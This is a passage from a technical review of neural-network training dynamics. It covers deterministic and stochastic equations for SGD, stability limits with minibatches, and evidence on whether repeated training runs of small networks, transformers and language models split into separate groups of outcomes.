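These results show that a deterministic equation can predict solutions that gradient flow misses. In the central flow, the learning rate sets both the speed of training and the region of weight space that training can enter. The oscillations seem to affect the long-term path only through their covariance. If so, two full-batch runs that differ only by rounding errors should oscillate differently but follow the same average path, at least where the approximation holds.

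The central flow does not cover minibatches. Cohen and colleagues doubt that SGD necessarily oscillates around any deterministic path, though they suggest an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs.

### Equations for the mean and spread of many runs

*Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) describes many training runs of a network at once, all starting from the same initial weights but each using its own random batches. One equation follows the mean m of the weights across runs, and another follows their covariance C, which measures how widely the runs have spread in each direction. Exact deterministic equations for the loss under SGD already exist for high-dimensional linear models, but they rely on a quadratic loss.

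The mean obeys

D_t m = −∇(L + ½Tr(CH)),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and the gradient treats C as fixed. The symbol D_t is the ordinary time derivative plus η/2 times the second time derivative, which corrects for replacing separate steps with continuous time. The expression in brackets is the effective loss. Its second part multiplies the variance in each direction by the curvature there, adds up the results and halves the total. For a small cloud, the effective loss is therefore the average loss of the copies.

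This extra term pushes the mean towards flatter regions when the curvature varies, and more strongly when the cloud is wider. It does not affect the mean when the curvature is the same everywhere, as in the one-weight example. The central flow is a special case in which C describes the bouncing of full-batch training.

Apart from one term, the covariance obeys

D_t C = −(CH + HC) + η⟨H_B C H_B⟩ + η Cov(g_B),

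where g_B and H_B are the gradient and second derivatives of one batch's loss, and the angle brackets average over batches. The first part narrows the cloud where the loss curves upwards and widens it where the loss curves downwards, as it does near a saddle point. The second part widens the cloud because finite steps overshoot. The third adds new variance because the copies draw different batches. The omitted term depends on how a batch's gradient varies together with its third derivatives, and it can either widen or narrow the cloud.

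For one weight with constant curvature h and gradient noise of variance σ², the right-hand side becomes

−2hC + ηh²C + ησ².

Setting this to zero gives C = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), the exact variance of SGD from the first section.

### When a stochastic differential equation is accurate

The ordinary SDE omits the term ηh²C, so its variance in the first section was ησ²/(2h). With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the two variances compare as follows.

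| Curvature | Variance of SGD | Variance of the SDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 19 | 0.053 | 0.0026 |
| 21 | grows without limit | 0.0024 |

Below the limit, the SDE underestimates the variance by a fraction ηh/2. It can therefore be accurate in the flat directions of a network and badly wrong in a few sharp ones. It also has no instability at 2/η, because it lacks the term that makes the variance grow there. More elaborate SDEs add corrections in powers of ηh, but Schmid and Murray point out that this series converges only when ηh is below 1.

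This makes more concrete the complaint by Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) that proofs about SDEs need unrealistically small learning rates. A smaller learning rate η reduces ηh at first, but it also raises the limit on h, which is 2/η. In full-batch training, progressive sharpening therefore continues for longer, and ηh climbs back towards 2 unless the network fits its data first. The SDE cannot describe that stage, because in the full-batch limit it has no noise and reduces to gradient flow.

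### Stability with minibatches

Minibatches change the stability limit because each batch has its own curvature. Suppose η = 0.1 and the curvature along one direction is 14 for half of the batches and 24 for the other half. The average curvature, 19, is below the full-batch limit of 2/η = 20. Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.4 or −1.4, and therefore the squared distance by 0.16 or 1.96. These factors average 1.06, so the mean squared distance grows by 6% per step.

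In general, leaving out a small correction, Schmid and Murray find that the variance diverges when the sharpness exceeds

2/(η(1 + κ/B)),

where B is the batch size and κ is the variance of the curvature across single examples, divided by the square of its average. Earlier analyses of SGD near a minimum had found the same effect. In the example κ/B is about 0.07, which lowers the limit from 20 to 18.7.

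A typical run in this example still converges, because taking one step of each kind shrinks the distance to 56% of its original value. The variance grows because a few runs draw many sharp batches in a row. Schmid and Murray leave open where real training settles between the point at which the variance diverges and the higher point at which typical runs become unstable. They checked the formula by taking single SGD steps from points along a full-batch run of a network with 545 weights. The formula correctly predicted how far the limit fell with smaller batches, but single steps cannot show where a whole SGD run settles.

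Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle during SGD. They define batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖²,

which is the curvature of each batch's own loss along its own gradient, averaged so that large gradients count for more. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size. The ordinary, full-batch sharpness levelled off lower, and smaller batches lowered it further.

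They also changed the learning rate during training. Raising it made the loss spike even when the full-batch sharpness was below both the old limit and the new one, so full-batch sharpness cannot determine stability under SGD. Lowering it let the sharpness rise again, but the sharpness settled below the level of a run that had used the lower rate from the start. The final sharpness therefore depends on the history of the run as well as its final settings. These results come from image classifiers trained by plain SGD, without momentum or Adam.

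Andreyev and Beneventano replaced minibatches with artificial noise to find out which feature of minibatch noise matters. The sharpness stayed well below 2/η when they gave every example a random weight at each step, which randomizes the curvature as well as the gradient, but not when they added Gaussian noise to the full gradient. They conclude that standard SDEs cannot predict where SGD settles. This is a fair criticism of SDEs whose noise does not depend on the network's weights, but Schmid and Murray note that an SDE whose noise changes with those weights includes the effect of varying curvature. Such an SDE still omits the effect of finite steps.

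Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, instead extend self-stabilization by adding noise to the equation for x. The average of x² must still equal 2α/β to stop the sharpness from rising. Noise now supplies some of this movement, so the bouncing does not have to be on the verge of growing by itself. The sharpness therefore settles below 2/η by about

ηβσ²/(4α),

where σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. In the two-weight example, noise with a variance of 80 lowers s from 20 to about 19. That is fairly weak noise, since its standard deviation is about 9 and the gradient along x is about 40.

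They trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the full-batch limit at 200.

| Network | Sharpness, full batch | Sharpness, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh units | 207.8 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | 131 |

The formula predicts that the gap between full-batch and minibatch sharpness is proportional to 1/B. In the fully connected network, the gap fell somewhat faster, as B^{−1.27}, closely following the measured noise, which fell as B^{−1.21}. These tests concern how the gap changes with batch size, because predictions of its absolute size are sensitive to how one measures α.

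The agreement does not establish the cause. The formula treats batch noise as a random push added to the gradient, but in Andreyev and Beneventano's experiment that kind of noise did not keep the sharpness low. Variation in curvature between batches also shrinks as 1/B, so it could produce a similar trend. Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law across their networks and learning rates. According to Schmid and Murray, the gap should depend on the spread of the weights in every direction, but the formula uses only the sharpest direction. Researchers can explain why smaller batches lower the sharpness, but they do not yet have a reliable formula for how much.

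### How well the moment equations predict real runs

Schmid and Murray first tested their equations on a two-layer linear network with eight weights, which had to learn two modes of different strengths. For each setting, they trained 800 copies from the same initial weights on fresh data. With small steps or large batches, both gradient flow and the new equations predicted the average loss well. With large steps and small batches, the new equations were much more accurate than gradient flow.

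They also predicted when the copies would spread apart. As the network learned each mode, the loss curved downwards in some directions and the copies spread out, then drew together again when the curvature changed sign. The predicted timing matched the real runs, but the predicted peaks in variance were too high. The error grew as the batches became smaller and the distribution of copies became more lopsided, and at the noisiest settings it was as large as the variance.

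The second test used a network with 4,753 weights, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. Schmid and Murray started 256 copies from a common point partway through training and followed them for 200 steps. The predicted mean matched the measured mean to within the uncertainty of averaging 256 runs. Leaving out the covariance increased the error by only about 4% to 13%, with the largest increase at the smallest batch size in that comparison. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value at low and moderate noise, even as the variance changed a hundredfold.

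With smaller batches, a few copies moved far from the rest, and the predictions became poor. At a batch size of 32, some copies diverged. A mean and a covariance cannot describe such a distribution well, because a few extreme copies can dominate both.

The size of the covariance matrix also limits these tests. The matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. The copies also all start from the same weights, so the tests cover the randomness of batches but not that of initial weights. Networks with different random initial weights can learn similar neurons in different positions, so averaging their weights may not give a meaningful network.

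A more basic limitation is that the equations assume the runs form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud that is small compared with the features of the loss. Schmid and Murray show this with a one-weight loss that has a narrow valley and a wider, deeper one. With a large learning rate, full-batch gradient descent enters the narrow valley and then escapes to the wide one. The equations correctly predict that the runs leave the narrow valley, because the variance grows rapidly where the curvature exceeds 2/η. But the variance grows so large that the calculation breaks down before it can predict where the runs go next, and Schmid and Murray had to restart it three steps later from the mean and variance of the simulated runs.

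Like the Gaussian theory for wide networks, the equations fail when runs separate permanently. In the two-valley example from the first section, six runs in ten end at +1 and four at −1. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance would place nearly four runs in ten within 0.5 of the hilltop, where none of them end. Schmid and Murray acknowledge that their theory cannot describe runs that settle into different minima. They do not expect higher moments to solve this problem, and adding them would make the equations much more complicated.

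## The view that training has several end states, each with its own probability

The two-valley loss from the first section, L = (θ² − 1)²/4, shows why a theory of training might have to predict the probabilities of several outcomes instead of a single trajectory. Gradient flow on this loss obeys

dθ/dt = θ − θ³.

From the hilltop at θ = 0 it never moves, while half of all noisy runs settle near −1 and half near +1.

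From a start of 0.1, gradient flow always goes to +1. SGD may not. Near the hilltop, each step multiplies θ by 1 + η and adds a random push with variance η²σ². All the later steps amplify an early push, so the first few pushes matter most. Together they have the same effect as moving the starting point by a random amount with variance

ησ²/(2 + η).

A run ends at −1 if this amount is below −0.1. The table gives the approximate share of such runs when σ² = 1, and how long a run that has settled in one valley typically stays there before noise moves it to the other.

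| Learning rate | Share of runs that go to −1 | Steps before a later switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | about 7,000 |
| 0.05 | 26% | about 2 million |
| 0.01 | 8% | about 10²⁴ |

At a learning rate of 0.001, only about four runs in a million go to −1.

The waiting times come from Kramers' formula, a standard result from physics, which makes the wait proportional to e^{ΔL/D}. Here ΔL is the height of the hill (1/4 in this case) and D = ησ²/2 is the strength of the noise. Halving the learning rate doubles the exponent. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) likewise states that gradient flow stays trapped in bad valleys in general, and that SGD escapes them only through a large and rare fluctuation.

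### Early splits and long-run shares

*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) proves results of this kind for SGD with one weight. If SGD starts a fixed distance from the hilltop and the noise has finite variance, it reaches the minimum of its own valley as η shrinks, provided that the number of steps is much larger than 1/η and much smaller than 1/η². Under these conditions, gradient flow reliably predicts which minimum SGD reaches.

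Close to a sharp peak, where the slope jumps from one value to another, SGD can keep a positive probability of ending in the valley on either side, however small the learning rate η becomes. In one example, the theory predicted that 28.5% of runs would go left, and 28.2% of 100,000 simulated runs did. On a smooth hilltop, SGD first stays near the top for about (1/(2η)) ln(1/η) steps, which is 230 steps when η = 0.01.

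These probabilities describe how runs split between valleys early in training. If training continued at a constant learning rate for long enough, runs would switch valleys many times and the starting point would stop mattering. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that SGD then spends exponentially more time in regions of low "energy", with the step size acting as the temperature. The energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the region SGD visits most may not contain the lowest loss. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calculates the long-run shares for a model with a wide valley and a narrow one, and finds that SGD's uneven noise gives the wide valley a larger share than uniform noise would.

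The proportion of runs that first settle in each valley can differ greatly from the long-run proportion. On the two-valley loss, the long-run proportions are equal, but at a learning rate of 0.01, 92% of runs starting at 0.1 settle in the right valley, and practically none ever switch. Long-run theory therefore applies only if training lasts long enough for runs to cross the barriers between valleys.

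### What noise does in high dimension

A real network has too many weights for anyone to plot the valleys of its loss. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, instead follow a few summary statistics, such as the length of the weight vector or its overlap with the direction the network has to find. They assume that each step uses one new example and that the learning rate is constant.

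Let u(θ) be one such statistic and let g be the gradient on one example. To second order, a step changes u by

−η g·∇u + (η²/2) gᵀ(∇²u)g.

Averaging over examples and dividing by η gives the rate of change per unit of time. If V is the covariance of single-example gradients, the limiting equation has three parts:

- the population drift, −∇L·∇u, which is the effect of gradient flow on the expected loss
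- a correction, (η/2) Tr(V∇²u)
- a random term (diffusion) with variance η ∇uᵀV∇u per unit of time.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the statistics converge to the solution of this equation as the dimension d grows. The main requirement is that, in the limit, all three parts depend only on the chosen statistics.

The correction can matter, for example, for the squared length of the weights, u = ‖θ‖². If the noise has variance v in each of d directions, the correction is ηdv. With η = c/d, it equals cv for any d, while the variance of the random term, 4ηv‖θ‖², goes to zero as d grows. In high dimension, a random step is almost perpendicular to the weights, so nearly every step lengthens them by nearly the same amount, a predictable effect that gradient flow leaves out.

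If η shrinks faster than 1/d, the correction and the random term both vanish and gradient flow is exact in the limit. But a unit of time takes 1/η steps and every step uses a new example, so training at such small η requires many more examples than dimensions. At η = c/d, which Ben Arous and colleagues call the critical scale, the number of examples required is proportional to d.

At the critical scale, the correction can create new fixed points, where the statistics stop changing. One of their examples is tensor PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction from noisy arrays of numbers. For arrays with four indices and a signal of strength λ, the overlap m with the hidden direction and the squared length r² of the rest of the weights obey

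dm/dt = 8m(λm² − R⁶) and dr²/dt = −16R⁶(r² − c),

where R² = m² + r². Under gradient flow c is zero, r² shrinks away, and any nonzero overlap eventually grows. With c = 1, r² settles at 1 instead. If λ = 8, the overlap then has stable fixed points at 0 and ±1 and unstable ones at about ±0.49. A run that starts with r² = 1 and an overlap of 0.4 falls back to zero, while one that starts at 0.6 learns the direction. At a tenth of the learning rate, the barrier is at only 0.011.

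### Two clusters and two hidden units

In tensor PCA, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, so every random start falls below the barrier. Ben Arous and colleagues also give two classification problems in which random starts lead to different outcomes.

In the simpler one, the data form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and the network has to tell them apart. It has two hidden ReLU units, each active only for inputs on the side its incoming weights point towards. Training includes a small penalty on the weights. The exact results hold in the limit where the dimension goes to infinity first and the clusters then become very tight.

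Each unit also has an output weight. If this weight is positive, the unit raises the probability of the first class, so training turns the unit towards the first cluster. If it is negative, the unit turns towards the second. The output weights keep their initial signs throughout training. If the two units have opposite signs, they cover both clusters and the network becomes an optimal classifier. If they have the same sign, both turn towards the same cluster and the network cannot recognize the other half of the data.

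Random output weights have the same sign half the time, so SGD first converges to a poor classifier with probability 1/2. Ben Arous and colleagues trained 500 networks in 500 dimensions, and the share that succeeded matched this prediction.

### Four clusters: the XOR problem

The harder problem has four clusters, at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular. The clusters at μ and −μ belong to one class, and those at ν and −ν belong to the other. This is a version of XOR, which no single-layer network can solve because no straight boundary separates the classes.

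Four hidden units are enough to solve it if each takes a different cluster. A unit's output weight determines which class it will respond to, and the sign of its initial overlap with μ or ν determines which of that class's two clusters it learns. All four combinations are equally likely, so each unit in effect picks a cluster at random. The probability that four units cover all four clusters is

4!/4⁴ = 24/256 = 3/32.

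Ben Arous and colleagues derive the same figure differently. SGD avoids first converging to a poor classifier only if exactly two of the four output weights are positive, which has probability 3/8, and each of the two pairs then splits correctly, which has probability 1/2 per pair. The probability that SGD first converges to a poor classifier is therefore 1 − (3/8)(1/2)² = 29/32. The same rule gives the two-cluster result, 1 − 2!/2² = 1/2.

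With K units, the probability of covering every cluster is

1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K,

which is equivalent to the formula in the paper.

| Hidden units | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 12 | 87% |
| 20 | 98.7% |

Extra units give the network more chances to cover each cluster, so adding them soon makes failure rare, as expected under the mean-field view. Ben Arous and colleagues present this as a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks succeed because some small part of them starts out well by chance. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) proves that SGD can also learn a related XOR problem with high probability, even though many of its examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. At a fixed width, however, failure does not disappear as the dimension grows.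 *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) also notes that success and failure both keep a positive probability in the clustered problem.

The number of end states depends on whether one counts fixed points or classifiers, and on whether unstable fixed points are included. The four-unit network has 24 stable fixed points, but they differ only in which unit covers which cluster, so all of them give the same classifier. The poor classifiers compute different functions, but their fixed points are unstable. A failed run has stalled and might still recover if training lasted much longer.

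In the two-cluster problem, recovery requires one unit to shrink to zero and then turn towards the other cluster. The unit cannot get past zero if the clusters are perfectly tight, because zero weights are a trap of the kind that Chen and colleagues described. It can if the clusters are more spread out, but recovery then takes far longer than the initial training.

These networks are tiny, and the theory covers only training on fresh data with a batch size of one. Whether larger models such as transformers also have bimodal results is an empirical question.

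### When random starting weights are enough

A defender of deterministic analysis can reasonably reply that the outcomes in these examples differ because the initial weights differ. One can therefore draw many starting points, follow the deterministic equation from each, and count how many reach each end state.

In the two-cluster problem, gradient flow can predict from the initial weights which runs will fail, and batch noise does not affect which ones do. The output weights start far enough from zero that the tiny fluctuations of SGD in high dimension cannot reverse their signs. When the clusters are tight, the correction to gradient flow on the expected loss also disappears.

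In the four-cluster problem, the outcome also depends on overlaps of about 1/√d. These are zero in the infinite-dimensional limit, so the equation does not determine which cluster a unit will align with. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore restore the signs by treating each overlap as just above or just below zero. This is safe when the clusters are very tight, because the overlaps then move away from zero too quickly for noise to reverse their signs.

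When clusters are spread out, a unit's small initial overlap with a cluster grows at a rate proportional to its size. At the critical learning rate, noise can build up to about the size of the initial overlap before the overlap becomes large. This scaling argument suggests that batch noise would sometimes determine which cluster a unit learns, so the initial weights alone would not determine which runs fail.

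The reply also fails when every run starts from the same point near a boundary, because there is then only one starting point to draw. On the two-valley loss, gradient flow started at 0.1 never ends in the left valley, but SGD started there with a learning rate of 0.1 ends in the left valley about a third of the time.

### Saddle points, where noise can decide

Ben Arous and colleagues' results for matrix PCA make it possible to calculate how much the noise contributes. This is the version of their tensor problem in which each example is a matrix, λvvᵀ plus noise, and the network has to find v. Its random start lies close to a saddle point at zero overlap. Let z be the overlap multiplied by √d. At a learning rate of 1/d it obeys

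dz = 4(λ − 1)z dt + 2√2 dW,

and its initial value has mean zero and variance 1. If λ is below 1, the drift pulls z back towards zero. If λ is above 1, the overlap grows, and its sign depends on the starting value plus the accumulated noise, which has an effective variance of 1/(λ − 1).

At λ = 2 this is also 1, so batch noise affects the outcome as much as the initial weights do. A calculation with Gaussian variables shows that a quarter of runs then end on the opposite side from where they started. At λ = 11, about a tenth do. When the learning rate is much smaller than 1/d, the noise term is negligible and the starting side determines the final side.

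Because the problem is symmetric, gradient flow from random starts would still put the correct share of runs, half, on each side. But it would put many individual runs on the wrong side. This error is harmless here because v and −v produce the same matrix, but it would matter if the solutions on the two sides of a saddle made different predictions.

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, provide the best evidence that noise near a saddle can be unimportant. They studied phase retrieval, where the label is the square of the input's component along a hidden direction. For a single neuron of fixed length and a very small learning rate, the overlap m follows

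dm/dt = 4m(1 − m²),

which is gradient flow on the two-valley loss at four times the speed. The time to leave the hilltop grows like log d. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, they started the deterministic equation from the actual small overlap, and it predicted this time well. Adding noise reproduced the spread between runs but hardly changed the typical time.

That result is about when runs leave the saddle. Noise can have little effect on this timing and still determine which way the runs go, which is the subject of the matrix calculation. Arnaboldi and colleagues also confirm that when the overlap is exactly zero, only solutions of the noisy equation leave the saddle.

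*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) extends this analysis to a wider family of single-neuron problems where the initial pull towards the answer is weak. From a random start, the limiting deterministic equation keeps the overlap at zero. Only the equation for small fluctuations shows whether zero attracts or repels the overlap, and in phase retrieval this can depend on the learning rate. When the label noise has variance 10, for example, zero repels the overlap at learning rates below about 0.0455/d. Between about 0.0455/d and 0.0475/d, zero attracts the overlap and delays learning. Above about 0.0475/d, the weights grow without limit. Gradient flow shows none of these changes because it has no learning rate.

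The distribution of the data also matters more near a saddle. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) proved in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* that the deterministic equations for many problems, including XOR networks with smooth activations, depend on the noise in the data only through its mean and variance, so the noise need not be Gaussian. The result holds when the initial weights and the cluster centres are spread over many coordinates. The fluctuations around a fixed point, however, also depend on other properties of the noise.

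The counterexample is a single-neuron problem with skewed inputs. The skew adds a push of order 1/√d, which is too small to appear in the deterministic equation but as large as the initial overlap. It can therefore change the probabilities of the outcomes on either side of the saddle. Two datasets with the same mean and variance could give the same deterministic path but different outcome probabilities.

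## Whether repeated training runs fall into separate groups

In the tiny networks of the previous section, chance determines whether a run produces a good classifier or a poor one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of transformers. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds and plotted every result instead of the average. At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with most runs either clearly succeeding or clearly failing.

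### Addition and counting

The addition models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer starting from the last digit, with markers to show which digits line up. The counting models received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and were trained to write out every number from the first to the second. Their training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and their test sequences had 60.

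The tests go beyond the training lengths because runs can look identical at those lengths. For example, one-layer counting models were almost perfect at length 30, but all of them failed at length 60.

At each model size, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 addition models or 250 counting models, differing only in seed, until they had converged on the training lengths. In the smallest addition models, no run could handle the longer sums. Successful runs appeared abruptly, without the results first spreading out and then slowly separating, once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer (components that let a transformer draw on earlier parts of its input). As the models grew further, a larger share of runs succeeded.

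### How a gradual change can look sudden

Researchers usually train one model at each size, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a particular size. Zhao and colleagues argue that the probability of learning such an ability may rise gradually with model size.

Suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful one scores 90%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
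|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises steadily with model size, while the most common result jumps between sizes 2 and 3. Someone who trains one model per size draws one result from each row. About 54% of the resulting curves contain a single clean jump, though not always at the same size, and about 39% fall at least once as the model grows. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because networks of different sizes still get unrelated starting weights.

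The real results followed this pattern. On the counting task, with the same data and settings, seed 93 gave the sharpest jump and seed 205 the steadiest improvement. On addition, the most common accuracy jumped at one size, while the average and the share of runs above 20% accuracy changed more gradually, except between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared.

The probability of success does not always rise with model size. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models without adding layers, average accuracy fell before it rose. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased, but over part of that range fewer runs succeeded.

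### Whether the scoring creates the groups

An answer in these tests counts as correct only if every digit is right, which could exaggerate small differences between runs. If errors are independent, models that get 95%, 99% and 99.9% of digits right get about 13%, 67% and 96% of 40-digit answers right.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also used an error measure without a pass/fail threshold, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. For each test sequence, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all sequences. They used the worst token because errors are rare, so averaging over all tokens would hide them.

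The addition runs still formed two groups. The counting runs did so less clearly. Even in the most divided case, only a quarter of them failed, and the failures formed a wide hump on a long tail. The pass mark alone therefore does not create the groups, although a smooth measure based on the worst token can still magnify small differences.

### A language model with its last layer reset

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output head with random weights. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They repeated the whole procedure 80 times for each mixture.

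| Share of multiple-choice data | MMLU accuracy across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | nearly all close to 0% |
| 10% | one group close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | all around 25% or more |

Guessing would give 25%, so a model that scores 0% is not producing valid answers. The runs split mostly by whether they relearned the answer format. Some runs in the upper group also recovered enough knowledge to beat guessing, but the groups do not cleanly separate models that know the material from models that don't.

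To check whether the two groups were an accident of sampling, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss on the exam questions. The test compares the cumulative curve of the results, which gives the share of runs at or below each value, with the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could have. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value is the probability that a sample of the same size from a single-peaked distribution would have a dip at least as large as the one observed. For the 10% mixture, the p-value was below 0.001.

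The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs, by contrast, had one smooth peak. Studies that compare only training loss, like much of the work on batch size, could easily miss such groups.

Runs of a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not split into groups at the 10% mixture, and all of them scored around 25% or more. They did split at lower shares of multiple-choice data, so a larger model or longer training seems to have changed the share at which the split occurs. Size may not be the whole reason, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs and the smaller one for two.

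The main limitation is that the 80 runs began with almost all their weights in common, which could make them more alike than independent pretraining runs. Resetting the output layers could also create an obstacle that ordinary pretraining does not have. The runs that started from scratch used small models and artificial data.

In one of those experiments, the failed runs had learned a different rule. The task was to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", the correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front ("Will the dog that can bark sleep?"), and a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first ("Can the dog that bark will sleep?"). Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The models also practised copying statements, some of which had a structure that encouraged the correct rule.

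When 90% of the copied statements were of this kind, three-layer models formed a single group at around 70% accuracy on questions where the rules disagree. Most six-layer models scored 100%, which means they used the correct rule, but some scored 0%, which means they used the simpler one. The dip test again rejected a single peak. The three-layer models apparently did not split in this case because they could not apply either rule consistently.

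### Image models with a single group

Other recipes show no sign of two groups. *The FID Lottery* measured the Fréchet inception distance of 25 image generators trained from different seeds. This metric compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The generators' average scores ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of about 1.3% of the mean. The variation stayed at roughly 1% to 2% across four model sizes and most of training.

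The paper describes the spread as Gaussian because the best and worst runs were 3.1 to 5.0 standard deviations apart, and a Gaussian sample of this size would give a gap of 3.5 to 3.9. The observed gaps are good evidence against an even split, since two tight groups of equal size would be only about 2 standard deviations apart. They are weaker evidence against rare outliers, since one bad run among 24 identical ones would be 5 standard deviations from the rest.

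When only the data order varied, most runs scored nearly the same, but a few scored noticeably worse. In a separate test at the highest learning rate, three of ten runs of the smallest model diverged, as did one of ten runs of the largest. A recipe that produces one group of runs at an ordinary learning rate can therefore produce two groups near the limit of stability, runs that diverge and runs that don't.

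Runs that form a single group can still differ enough to matter. For the largest generator, the best seed took one million steps to reach the score that the worst seed reached after two million.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for groups in how training progressed rather than in the final scores. They recorded statistics of the weights during 40 runs of each task, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which divides each run into a sequence of stages. All 40 runs of a ResNet-18 image classifier went through the same stages in the same order. One-layer transformers learning modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) reached a low loss through several different sequences of stages, and some needed thousands more epochs than others.

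This difference depended on the stability of training as well as the task. When Hu and colleagues removed the normalization layers and shortcut connections that stabilize the image classifier, its runs became more sensitive to the random seed. Stabilizing the arithmetic models made their runs more alike. But different training routes are weaker evidence of separate end states than different final scores are, because slow and fast runs can reach the same solution.

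### Two groups in a computer-use agent

Results can also form groups when the runs trained on different data. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots. They trained it to correct particular mistakes, such as failing to click the "Remote" filter on a copy of a job site. The filter correction was the hardest of the three whose variation they analysed in detail.

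In ten runs, the share of test screenshots on which the model clicked correctly seemed to form two groups. A statistical fit put 40% of runs near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The dip test gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Sahu and Pandey say it rejects a single peak. With five runs, the p-value was 0.38. A comparison of fitted distributions did favour two groups, so the evidence is suggestive.

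To find the cause, they collected three separate training datasets and trained on each with eight seeds. On this task, the choice of dataset accounted for 48% of the variance and the training seed for about 10%. Most of the remainder was variation between runs that neither factor explained. In another test, training the same configuration twice gave success rates of 0.05 and 0.86. On the two easier tasks, the choice of dataset accounted for only 16% to 22% of the variance and the seed for less than 10%. All these shares are rough estimates because there were only three datasets.

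Collecting a new dataset changes training more than reshuffling the same examples, because some datasets contain more examples of the right click than others. These differences may explain part of the apparent split. In Sahu and Pandey's experiments, three of ten runs on new datasets had a success rate below 0.10, compared with none of 24 runs on subsets of one dataset.

The split also depended on the model. The original agent almost never chose the right click before training, so training had few correct clicks to reinforce. A second agent, with 7 billion parameters, learned the same click reliably.

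### Language models pretrained from several seeds

Full pretraining runs give more direct evidence, but there are far fewer of them. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. On the same test, the correlation between each model's gender bias about occupations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A range this wide can come from one broad group of models as easily as from two narrow ones.

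van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found that pretraining was largely stable. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. Statistics of the weights showed these two runs departing from the others long before their accuracy dropped. As an early warning this was of little use, because a reliable prediction of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

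The outlier test checked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. It can find one or two unusual runs but not a large group. If three of the ten runs had been equally bad, each would have been only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so the test would have missed all three.

Training runs with similar average accuracy can also differ in particular skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models from the same family on single prompts, again with ten seeds per size. One prompt contained a sequence of numbers that started to repeat, and the model had to continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million.

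In the successful runs, the models learned the skill abruptly, but at different times. To see what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from just after the sudden improvement into a saved copy of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so learning which parts of the input to attend to seems to have been the main obstacle.

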